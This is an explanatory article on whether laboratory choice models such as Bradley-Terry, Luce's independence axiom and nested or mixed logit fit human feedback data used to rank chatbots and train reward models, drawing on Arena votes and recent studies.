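# Do laboratory-tested models of human choice fit real AI feedback data?

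## Choice models, feedback data and what transfer means

Developers train and rank AI chatbots partly on human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, score an answer on a scale, press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or write an answer for the chatbot to imitate. Using these responses to train or rank a chatbot requires assuming a choice model, which is a formula that gives the probability of each possible choice from the options and a few parameters. Most of the formulas in use are decades old, and psychologists and economists developed them for other material, such as gambles, consumer goods, ways of getting to work and simple perceptual tasks. Even if they work well there, they may not fit the choices of people reading chatbot answers.

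### From a click to a score

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, Lambert (2026) describes asking two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT running GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish in February 2025. One poem was in tidy rhyming couplets, while the other rhymed loosely and played on the belief that goldfish have a three-second memory. Nobody can look up which poem is better the way they can look up who is president of the United States.

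Suppose a visitor makes the same request on Arena, the public website that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described under its earlier name. The visitor sees two poems side by side, without the names of the chatbots that wrote them, and has four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, both are bad. The visitor likes the couplets and clicks left, and the site then shows the names. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the vote helps shape the public leaderboards, and the company passes some of its users' feedback to the models' developers.

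Arena adds the click to the leaderboard's other votes, which numbered more than three million by spring 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). It fits one score per chatbot to these votes and ranks the chatbots by score.

In training, the click becomes one example for a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score answers. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. Suppose it currently scores the couplets 1.0 and the looser poem 0.4. Under the formula derived below, those scores imply a 65% chance that a person picks the couplets. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the actual choice, so the loss is 0.44 for this click and would have been 1.04 for a click on the looser poem. Training adjusts the reward model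 to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two uses share a formula but score different things. A leaderboard scores a whole chatbot, averaging over every prompt that visitors typed, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Evidence that the formula works for leaderboards therefore isn't enough by itself to show that it works for reward models.

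### The kinds of feedback

Developers pay or recruit annotators to compare, rate or write answers, and they keep deployment logs, which record what users of a released product did. Most training data comes from sources like these rather than from visitors to a public website. The table compares these kinds of data with an ordinary laboratory study of choice.

| Data | Options | Stakes | Repetition | Control |
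|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choice task | Two or more, with a few stated attributes | Often a payment that depends on the choice | Often the same question many times | Experimenter sets nearly everything |
| Annotator's paired comparison | Two answers to one prompt | A wage, whichever answer wins | Many judgements, on new text each time | Developer sets instructions and screen |
| Rating | One answer and a remembered standard | A wage, or nothing | Varies | Developer sets the scale |
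| Demonstration | Anything the person could have written | A wage | Usually one answer per prompt | Developer sets the prompt |
| Public vote | Two anonymous answers | The visitor's own curiosity or need | A few votes per visitor | Platform picks the chatbots, visitor writes the prompt |
| Deployment log | Usually one answer, then whatever the user does next | The user's own task | Irregular | Very little |

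Datasets differ widely in how often the same person or the same choice recurs. Chiang and colleagues tabulate an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of about 2,400 per person. Their own Arena data, as of January 2024, held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three per person. Neither dataset resembles a laboratory session in which one participant chooses between the same two gambles twenty times. Arena compares the same two chatbots repeatedly, but visitors write their own prompts, so the same pair of answers hardly ever recurs.

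Annotators also work under instructions, which run to many pages in some projects, and they must apply the developer's priorities, which may differ from their own. They often record more than which answer they prefer. One early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Lambert notes that developers still reduced such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discarded the strength of the preference.

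Ratings require a person to hold a standard in mind, a difficulty that comparisons mostly avoid. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, could separate the two kinds of judgement because Arena asks visitors to compare two chatbots but also lets them vote "both are bad", which is a kind of rating. They analysed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while the stronger chatbot's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which chatbot was better. The log contains no prompts or answers, so the controls for harder questions rely on tags and language labels. However, the rise also appears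 when the same voter judges the same pair again later.

Demonstrations and logs resemble laboratory choice data less closely. A person who writes an example answer has in some sense chosen it over every other answer, but nobody records the alternatives. Logged behaviour may not express a preference at all. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, mention time spent on a page, closing a tab and repeating a question as signals that developers may use. A user might close a tab because they found what they needed or because they gave up.

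### Random utility and the Bradley-Terry model

Nearly all the formulas are based on the idea of random utility. Each option has a utility, a number for how much the person likes it, and the person picks the option with the highest utility. The utility has a fixed part, which will be the score, and a random part that varies between people or occasions. Choice probabilities then follow from the distribution of the random part. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) describes the version for which McFadden shared the Nobel prize in economics.

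Take two answers, A and B, with scores *a* and *b*, and write *d* for the gap *a* − *b*. Add independent noise to each. The person picks A whenever B's noise is smaller than A's noise plus *d*. Now let the noise follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)). If A's noise happens to equal *x*, the chance that A wins is exp(−exp(−(*x* + *d*))). To get the overall chance, average this over all values of *x*, weighting each by its Gumbel density, exp(−*x*) · exp(−exp(−*x*)). The substitution *t* = exp(−*x*) turns the average into the integral of exp(−*t*(1 + exp(−*d*))) for *t* from zero to infinity, which is simply

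P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option one score and makes the log-odds that one option beats another equal to the difference between their scores. Ernst Zermelo derived the formula in 1929 to rate competitors in a tournament, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. Replacing the Gumbel noise with normal noise would give a similar model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

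Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The size of the noise also can't be determined from win rates, because doubling both the noise and every gap between scores leaves the win rates unchanged. A large fitted gap can therefore mean that people like one answer much more, or that they like it slightly more and judge very consistently.

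Suppose three chatbots A, B and C have scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.

| Pair | Gap | Win rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.6 | 65% | 1.822 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 60% | 1.492 |
| A against C | 1.0 | 73% | 2.718 |

Because gaps between scores add, the odds follow the product rule, which says that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Here the first two matches have odds of 1.822 and 1.492, and their product is 2.718, the odds of the last match. If voters instead preferred A to C 80% of the time, odds of 4 to 1, and the other two rates stayed the same, no set of three scores could reproduce the results.

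The rule becomes very restrictive when there are many chatbots. The Arena log of August 2024 covers 129 chatbots, or 8,256 possible pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own win rate. The Bradley-Terry model has to derive all of these win rates from 128 score gaps.

### Pairs and larger menus

Votes on pairs are enough to test the product rule. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, test it by comparing the direct odds between two chatbots with the odds implied by their results against shared opponents. The economist Gérard Debreu described in 1960 how the rule might fail. Suppose there are two recordings of the same piece of music and a third record of something quite different, and listeners split evenly between the third record and either of the other two. The product rule then implies that they will also split evenly between the two recordings.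 But if those recordings differ only in that one has slightly cleaner sound, nearly everybody will choose the cleaner one.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the stronger assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The psychologist Duncan Luce made it the axiom of his theory of choice in 1959. It holds automatically with Gumbel noise, because on a menu of any size each option's share is proportional to the exponential of its score. If A, B and C from the example appear on one screen, their shares are 52%, 29% and 19%, and the odds of A over B are still 1.82. If independence holds across all menus, the product rule follows. But the product rule does not imply independence, because people might obey it on every pair and still shift between A and B once C appears beside them. Testing for such a shift requires showing people three answers at once,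 and Arena's battles show only two.

Transport economists teach the problem with buses. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, a traveller chooses between a car and a bus that take equally long, and only travel time matters. Half the travellers drive. The bus company then paints some of its red buses blue, and an analyst lists red bus and blue bus as separate options. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds of car over red bus to stay at one to one, so the formula gives each option a third, and the share of travellers who drive falls from half to a third. Surely the car should keep its half and the buses should share the rest, since only their colour has changed. The odds of car over red bus would then be two to one, which the formula doesn't allow. Economists built nested and correlated models to allow for this.

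A context effect occurs when the other options shown change how often people choose one option over another. The two options might be a short answer and a long, more thorough one. Psychologists have concentrated on three such effects.

- **Similarity effect:** a second long answer, much like the first, takes its share mainly from the first, so the short answer gains on the original long one.
- **Attraction effect:** a new answer that is both longer and less thorough than the long one, though still more thorough than the short one, makes the long answer look good and raises its share.
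- **Compromise effect:** a new answer that is far longer and more thorough than either leaves the original long answer in the middle, and the middle position draws people to it.

All three effects violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they differ in which models they rule out. The similarity effect is the one in the blue bus example, and models with correlated noise can accommodate it. An attraction effect strong enough to raise the long answer's absolute share is incompatible with every random utility model whose utilities stay the same when the menu grows, because in those models a new option can only take choosers away from the old ones. Experiments with chatbot answers are needed to test whether such effects occur in chatbot feedback.

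The issue matters even for developers who train only on pairs. Lambert and colleagues describe projects in which people picked from four answers, or scored and ranked six or more. Splitting these records into pairs and fitting the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people would have judged each pair the same way without seeing the other answers.

Researchers who learn from demonstrations and other behaviour also apply Luce's formula to larger menus, and they call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational. Such a person chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are likelier but not certain. A multiplier on the values, usually written β, sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. With values of 1.0, 0.4 and 0, a β of 1 gives the shares above, a β of 5 puts about 95% on the best action, and a β of zero makes all three equally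 likely. For a written demonstration, the menu contains every text the person might have produced, and the analyst has to imagine it.

### Three things that might transfer

When someone says a choice model "works" on AI feedback, they may mean its form, its fitted parameters or the mental process it describes.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option one score and uses a fixed curve to convert score gaps into win rates. One can test it by fitting scores to some of the votes and predicting others, especially votes on pairs that were missing from the first batch. A leaderboard that looks sensible is much weaker evidence. Chiang and colleagues point out that their estimates remain well defined even when the model is false. The procedure then finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real win rates, and a suitable correction keeps the margins of error valid. This is useful in a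 ranking method because it lets Arena publish a stable ranking whether or not voters obey the product rule.

Parameters are the numbers inside the form, such as the scores, the amount of noise or the threshold an answer must reach before a person accepts it. They can fail to carry over even when the form carries over. In Chen and colleagues' simple model, a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches a threshold. Their results are consistent with that form, but a threshold fitted to votes from 2023 would predict too few rejections in 2024. The same may happen between groups of people. Lambert and colleagues leave open whether the preferences annotators express at work, under instructions, carry over to the chatbot's eventual users.

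The same choice formula has already been used with two different accounts of the mental process, meaning what goes on in the person who chooses. In a recollection in ACCESS Magazine, McFadden credits Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak with the work he drew on. The psychologists, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, treated individual choice as inherently random. McFadden kept the mathematics but assumed that each person chooses deterministically, with the randomness representing what the analyst does not know about people and options.

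Votes seldom show whether a split result comes from individuals wavering or from people preferring different things. Suppose A beats B in 65% of votes. Every visitor might waver, picking A with probability 0.65 on each occasion. Or 65% of visitors might always prefer A while the others always prefer B. Such stable differences between people are called preference heterogeneity. If a thousand visitors are drawn at random and each votes once, the two populations produce the same distribution of results. The Bradley-Terry model will therefore predict the next thousand votes equally well in both.

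Asking the same people again would show whether they waver or have settled tastes. Visitors who waver and don't remember their first vote would repeat it about 55% of the time, while visitors with settled tastes would always repeat it. Feedback data rarely include a second vote by the same person on the same two answers. The difference matters a great deal to a developer, though. If everyone wavers, training the chatbot to write like A suits everyone about equally well. If tastes are settled, the same training gives 35% of users an answer they would always have rejected.

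## The view that a simple model is good enough

On this view, developers can use the Bradley-Terry model without believing that anyone chooses the way it describes. The model condenses many votes into one score per option, and its errors matter only if they make the scores unsuitable for their purpose.

Fang and colleagues give a reason for making the Bradley-Terry model the default. When an analyst knows only each option's average win rate against the others, many different tables of pairwise win rates fit those averages. Of these, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest entropy, which means that it adds as little as possible to what the averages already imply. The normal distribution likewise has the highest entropy among distributions with a given mean and variance.

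### The closest fit

A model is misspecified when its assumed form does not match the process that produced the data. Chiang and colleagues noted that fitting a misspecified Bradley-Terry model still finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real win rates. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, which also minimizes the average loss. With a very large number of votes, this loss has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the votes, which does not depend on the scores, so minimizing the loss minimizes the other part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the predicted win rates are from the real ones, with each pair weighted by its share of the votes.

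The closest fit predicts each option's total number of wins exactly, which follows from setting the slope of the loss to zero. In the earlier example of three chatbots that break the product rule, A beats B in 65% of votes, B beats C in 60% and A beats C in 80%. If every pair meets equally often, the closest fit predicts about 67.5%, 62.5% and 77.5%. Each prediction is off by about 2.5 percentage points, but A's two rates still add up to 145% and the ranking is correct, so the fit is good enough for someone who only wants the ranking. Bakshi and colleagues' test addresses how badly real votes break the rule on Arena.

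The closest fit also depends on which pairs people compare. If no one compared A with C, the model would match the other two rates exactly and put A's win rate over C at about 74%, six points too low. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), Arena corrects for uneven pairing by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the platform would pick that pair, so rarely shown pairs count as much as common ones. Developers who train reward models usually can't make this correction, because hardly any pair of answers comes up twice.

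### Why the right order may be enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, start from this difference. The Arena data they describe had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so a developer with 1,000 answers has 500 votes. Those votes are too few to determine a separate score for each answer, so the reward model has to learn which features of a text go with winning and apply this to texts that nobody has judged.

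Sun and colleagues argue that the developer needs only scores that put the answers in the right order. Suppose a chatbot writes 500 answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Cubing every score, or applying any other function that rises with the score, leaves the same answer on top. So it doesn't matter whether the noise in people's choices follows the Gumbel distribution, the normal distribution or something else. The argument assumes only that each answer has one true value and that annotators pick the better answer more reliably as the gap in value widens.

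By the same reasoning, developers could do without the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether an answer had won its comparison, without considering the other answer, and used the output as a score. In more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two Anthropic datasets, they tested how well each approach picked the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

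However, these runs provide little evidence about real annotators. The researchers used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and added errors using the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated annotators therefore followed that model exactly and all shared one set of values. The formal guarantee is also demanding, since it requires the learned order to agree with the annotators on more than 85% of pairs. In the noisiest simulated data, 38% of the labels were wrong.

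The standard way of training a chatbot also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, not just their order. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the usual objective, which is to maximise the average score minus a penalty, of strength λ, for drifting away from the original chatbot. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the original chatbot was equally likely to write either of the two goldfish poems, which have scores of 1.0 and 0.4, then with λ at 0.2 the trained chatbot writes the couplets 95% of the time. If the gap were half as large, it would write them 82% of the time, although the order would be the same.

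Halving every gap does no harm if the developer also halves λ. But no single λ can correct a reward model that exaggerates some gaps and understates others. Training averages over prompts, so a chatbot with limited capacity would improve most on the prompts where the reward model exaggerates the gaps.

### When errors average out

Another defence is that individual votes contain many mistakes, but these cancel out in a large pool. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a version of this claim in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions applied. An answer's utility to a particular annotator is its average utility plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. If the deviations are independent across answers and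 follow the same distribution for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers by average utility. The distribution can be normal, uniform or almost any other ordinary shape.

Misclicks and lapses of attention may come close to meeting these conditions, provided the underlying preference is stable. A habit of favouring long answers does not meet them, because it pushes every vote in the same direction, so collecting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

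Choosing the wrong curve does little harm to the ranking. Suppose win rates rise with the gap in utility, but not along a logistic curve. An option with higher utility then does better against every opponent, so it wins more often in total. If all pairs meet equally often, the logistic model's fit matches these totals and ranks the options correctly. Its predicted win rates may still be wrong. A developer who needs accurate probabilities can use the model in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026), which keeps one score per option but learns the curve from the data, requiring only that it never slopes downwards. This model could improve predictions for football, baseball and tennis.

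### When people want different things

Disagreement between people is harder to average away. Suppose that 70% of users gain one unit of utility from getting answer A instead of B, while the other 30% lose three units. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. Now let each user vote according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. A user in the majority picks A with probability 0.731, and one in the minority with probability 0.047. A's overall share is

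0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526,

or about 53%. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled votes gives A a score 0.10 higher than B's. Making the minority's loss larger barely changes this. Even if they lost a thousand units, A would still get 51% of the votes, because nobody can do more than vote for B every time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves the majority a small inconvenience, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

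They also prove that the pooled fit ranks options by their Borda count whenever all pairs are compared equally often. An option's Borda count, a quantity from voting theory, is its average chance of beating another option picked at random. The result follows from the matching of totals above, because an option with a higher score has more predicted wins, and its predicted wins equal its actual wins.

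With two options, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with three it can lose to another option by a clear majority. Suppose that 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone votes accordingly. A wins 60% of its votes against each of the other two. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks B first and predicts that B beats A in 58% of votes, rather than the actual 40%. If the analyst removes C, which is nobody's favourite, the model ranks A first.

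This may not be a fault. Someone might reasonably prefer a rule that gives each person one vote to one that adds up utilities, since adding them requires a common unit for how much different people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who uses Borda scores should not describe them as the average benefit to users.

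A better formula would not solve the problem either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose everyone votes for the answer they prefer, and A wins 70% to 30%. If each person in the majority gains one unit from getting A and each person in the minority loses one, A is better on average by 0.4. If each person in the minority loses three instead, B is better by 0.2, even though the votes are the same.

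Pooling also caused problems in a real dataset. Anthropic asked annotators to pick the more helpful answer in one part of its data and the more harmless answer in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both together, without recording which instruction applied. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of these prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness for 52%, and the combined one for 25%.

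They then trained a model on the combined data that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the rate to 13%. This model agreed with annotators on 66% of the helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model. Conflicting instructions create an unusually sharp division, and a developer who had kept the labels could have trained two models.

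### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that the ordinary fit underweights people with strong preferences. They assume that utilities are linear in some features of the answers and that the differences in features between paired answers are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the fit recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, up to scale. A person's weight is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over pairs, where *p* is their chance of picking the first answer. This product is largest when the person is equally likely to pick either answer and close to zero when they are nearly certain to pick one. In the example of A and B, it is 0.20 for someone in the majority and 0.05 for someone in the minority, who cares three times as much.

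They propose changing the loss. The usual loss depends on the probability that the reward model gave to the winning answer. The sign estimator counts only whether the winner had the higher score, so training favors scores that match the majority's preference on each pair. This recovers the order of average utilities if people's utilities lie symmetrically around the average, so that anyone who likes an answer more than average has a counterpart who likes it less by the same amount. The 70/30 example violates this assumption because the minority is far below the average and nobody is equally far above it. The sign estimator would also score A higher in that example.

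Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 personas simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each based on a summary of one real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the model gave the probability that each persona would prefer one answer to the other. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate each persona's utilities and the average across personas. They then generated individual votes and fitted both methods to the votes.

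With 200,000 votes, the ordinary fit pointed about 63 degrees away from the average preference, and the sign estimator pointed 41 degrees away. An angle of 90 degrees would mean no relation. The ordinary fit disagreed with the average preference on about 13% of the pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on just under 8%. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some departure from it.

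The ordinary fit still ordered about 87% of the pairs correctly, which could give some support to the simple model. But the personas did not differ much, with two of them typically giving probabilities about ten percentage points apart for the same pair of answers. When the researchers exaggerated the differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew. All the judgements came from one language model, so the size of the problem among real users is unknown.

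### When annotators see four answers

Assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can cause a different failure, in which the reward model learns to prefer the less popular kind of answer. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) explains this with three answers. Two are nearly identical, and 60% of people like that kind. The other 40% like the third answer. If all three appear together, the two similar answers split their supporters and get 30% each, while the third gets 40%. Luce's formula matches these shares by giving the third answer a score 0.29 higher than either of the others. Training on that score pushes the chatbot towards what the minority wants. If annotators had seen only one of the similar answers beside the third, the similar answer would have won 60% to 40% and received the higher score.

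Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with reward models built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Their only prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be concise and GPT-4's more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. When each training example had one answer of each type, the reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each had one concise answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the concise answers higher. The simulated annotators still chose an informative answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers.

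The researchers considered the flaw mild in the standard pipeline, in which developers fit a reward model to pairs of answers and then train the chatbot to score highly on it, because a pair has no third answer that could split the vote. They suggested that breaking a larger menu into pairs might be more robust, though they expected it could have other flaws.

They also showed that comparing answers in pairs is not enough to protect every training method. Some methods have no separate reward model and instead score an answer by the chatbot's own probability of writing it. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a short idea that the chatbot can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer a long one that it can phrase in 100 ways. To match the votes, the chatbot must make each phrasing of the short idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the long one. The short idea's phrasings then have a total weight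 of 15, against 100 for the long idea's, so the chatbot expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time.

### One leaderboard for a divided public

Haghtalab and colleagues show that a single ranking can serve a large minority badly. In their example, 60% of users rank six chatbots from *a* to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. They also construct a second population, with ten different rankings, in which every pair of chatbots has the same win rate as in the first. Because the win rates match, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the chatbots from *a* to *f* in both populations. Users who try the top three will always find their favourite in the second population, but 40% of users in the first will find only the three chatbots they like least.

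They call a top-*k* list locally stable unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside chatbot to everything on the list. The top three in the first population fail this test because 40% of users, more than one third, prefer *f* to all of them.

To see whether this could happen in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues built a simulated population from about 140,000 Arena votes. They took the 20 highest-ranked chatbots and the 20 largest categories of prompt, and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking to each category. For each category, they simulated a cluster of users whose rankings varied randomly around the category's ranking. When users within a cluster agreed closely, the top-four and top-five lists from the overall Bradley-Terry ranking were unstable. With more variation, only the top-five list was unstable, and with a lot of variation every list was stable. The two alternative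 methods they propose gave stable lists throughout.

The simulation treats each category of prompt as a separate group of people, although one visitor may ask for a poem and then for help with code. The theory also assumes that every user has a fixed ranking and applies it consistently. The new methods choose each user's next pair based on earlier answers, and the number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly in proportion to *k*, but Arena's visitors cast only a few votes each. The proven guarantee for a single list of *k* chatbots is also loose. It allows slightly more than 16/*k* of users to prefer a chatbot outside the list, so it guarantees nothing unless the list has more than 16 entries.

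A platform that records the language people write in can fit a separate Bradley-Terry model for each one, a simpler remedy that may capture part of the benefit. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that votes are much more similar among people writing in the same language. Separate models keep the simple formula but give up the single ranking, and they don't help with disagreements among people who share a language.

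### How lopsided the vote has to be

The simple model is safest for ranking options when one wins by a wide margin. Suppose everyone votes for the option they prefer and A beats B. B can be better on average only if B's voters would lose more from A, on average, than A's voters would gain. The loss would have to be more than about 1.2 times the gain if A won 55% of the vote, 2.3 times at 70%, and nine times at 90%. A developer can therefore usually trust the ranking when one chatbot wins 90% of votes against another, unless a few users have far more at stake than the rest, as in the Pell Grant example.

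The sizes of the gaps are less trustworthy, because pooled votes do not show whether individuals waver or disagree with each other. A gap of 0.10 could mean that everyone finds A very slightly better, or it could come from the 70/30 population, where training the chatbot to write like A leaves 30% of users three units worse off each.

The fitted scores can also fail when the population changes. If the two groups in the 70/30 example became equal in size, perhaps because the chatbot launched in a new country, A's share would fall from 53% to 39%. The pooled score gap would still predict 53%, and the developer couldn't tell from the gap that the prediction was wrong.

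## The view that richer choice models are needed

On this view, the theory of choice carries over to AI feedback, but developers are using too early a version of it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each option has its own independent noise. Psychologists and economists dropped that assumption decades ago because of cases like Debreu's recordings, and their later models let similar options share some noise. Chatbot votes can test one prediction of these models, that voters will pick the better of two nearly identical chatbots more often than the chatbots' scores imply.

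### Shared noise cancels out

The correlated probit model shows why. As in Thurstone's model, each option's utility is a score plus normally distributed noise, but the noise can be correlated across options. Suppose a visitor to Arena is unusually impatient with cheerful introductions. A chatbot's score reflects average tastes, so this visitor's impatience counts as noise. If both chatbots write such introductions, they lose the same amount of utility, and the visitor's choice depends on their other differences.

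Let the noise have variance σ² for every option and correlation ρ between A and B. The difference between their noise terms then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If A's score is higher by *d*,

P(A beats B) = Φ(*d* / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With σ at 1 and *d* at 0.5, A wins 64% of the time if the noise is uncorrelated and 76% if the correlation is 0.75.

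Bakshi and colleagues treat this as a difference in decisiveness, meaning how steeply the odds of winning rise with the gap between two scores, for a given kind of pair. They multiply the score gap by a number *k*, which is 1 for unrelated chatbots. If unrelated chatbots have a noise correlation of ρ₀ and related ones have ρ, the formula above gives

*k* = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

In the example, *k* is 2, and the product rule fails. Suppose A is an update of B, and an unrelated chatbot C has the same score as B. A beats C in 64% of votes, and B and C each win half of the votes between them. A model with one score per chatbot predicts that A also beats B in 64% of votes, but A wins 76%.

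The nested logit model reaches a similar result by sorting options into nests. Each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, which is lower when its members are more alike. Within a nest, people choose by Luce's formula with every score divided by λ. They also choose between nests by Luce's formula, where a nest's score is λ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(score/λ) over its members. In the bus example, the car and both buses have a score of zero, so the buses' nest scores λ · log 2 and the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). At λ = 1 the car gets the same implausible third as under the ordinary formula. Its share rises to 41% at λ = 0.5 and approaches its original half as λ approaches zero.

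When the menu contains only the two buses, there is one nest, and the log-odds are the score gap divided by λ, so *k* equals 1/λ. In the nested logit, λ therefore affects both the odds between two near-copies and how they split votes when an option from outside the nest is added. Arena's pairwise data can test only the odds, so Bakshi and colleagues used language-model judges and human ratings to study larger menus.

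Mixed logit produces the same pattern from differences between people. Each person weighs an option's features differently and chooses by Luce's formula, and an option's overall share is the average of these individual probabilities. Suppose A and B are two versions of a chatbot that writes long answers, while C writes short ones. Half of the visitors gain two units of utility from a long answer, and the other half lose two. Everyone values A 0.5 units more than B, and B and C have the same average utility.

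A beats B in 62% of votes. Against C, A wins 92% of votes from the half of visitors who like long answers and 18% from the other half, or 55% overall, while B wins 50%. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, these results against C imply that A should beat B only 55% of the time. The mismatch occurs even though each visitor follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with independent noise. Visitors disagree about length, a feature A and B share, so the disagreement affects votes against C but not votes between A and B.

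Some training methods already use this idea. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one, MixDPO, which averages its predicted probabilities over a learned distribution of how sensitive people are to differences between answers.

### Related chatbots on Arena

AI companies keep releasing near-copies of their chatbots, such as updates or smaller versions. Bakshi and colleagues tested the prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Before using any votes, they labelled how the chatbots in each pair were related, based on public names and documentation. They then jointly fitted the scores and one multiplier for each kind of related pair, excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 50 votes. The table gives the multipliers with 95% intervals, and results from a later set of votes.

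| Relation | Example | 2024 log | 2025 votes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one chatbot | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) | 1.35 (1.12 to 1.62) |
| Two sizes from one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) | 1.25 (1.17 to 1.34) |
| Same company, different generations | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) | 1.12 (1.07 to 1.17) |

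A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from the two chatbots' results against shared opponents. If unrelated chatbots share no noise, the 2024 multipliers correspond to noise correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. But unrelated chatbots probably do share some noise, because companies train them in similar ways, and that would make the correlations higher.

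Bakshi and colleagues found the same pattern without fitting *k*, by comparing each pair's direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by shared opponents. For unrelated pairs, the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of implied log-odds, almost exactly the 1 that the product rule requires. The rise was 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for chatbots from the same company.

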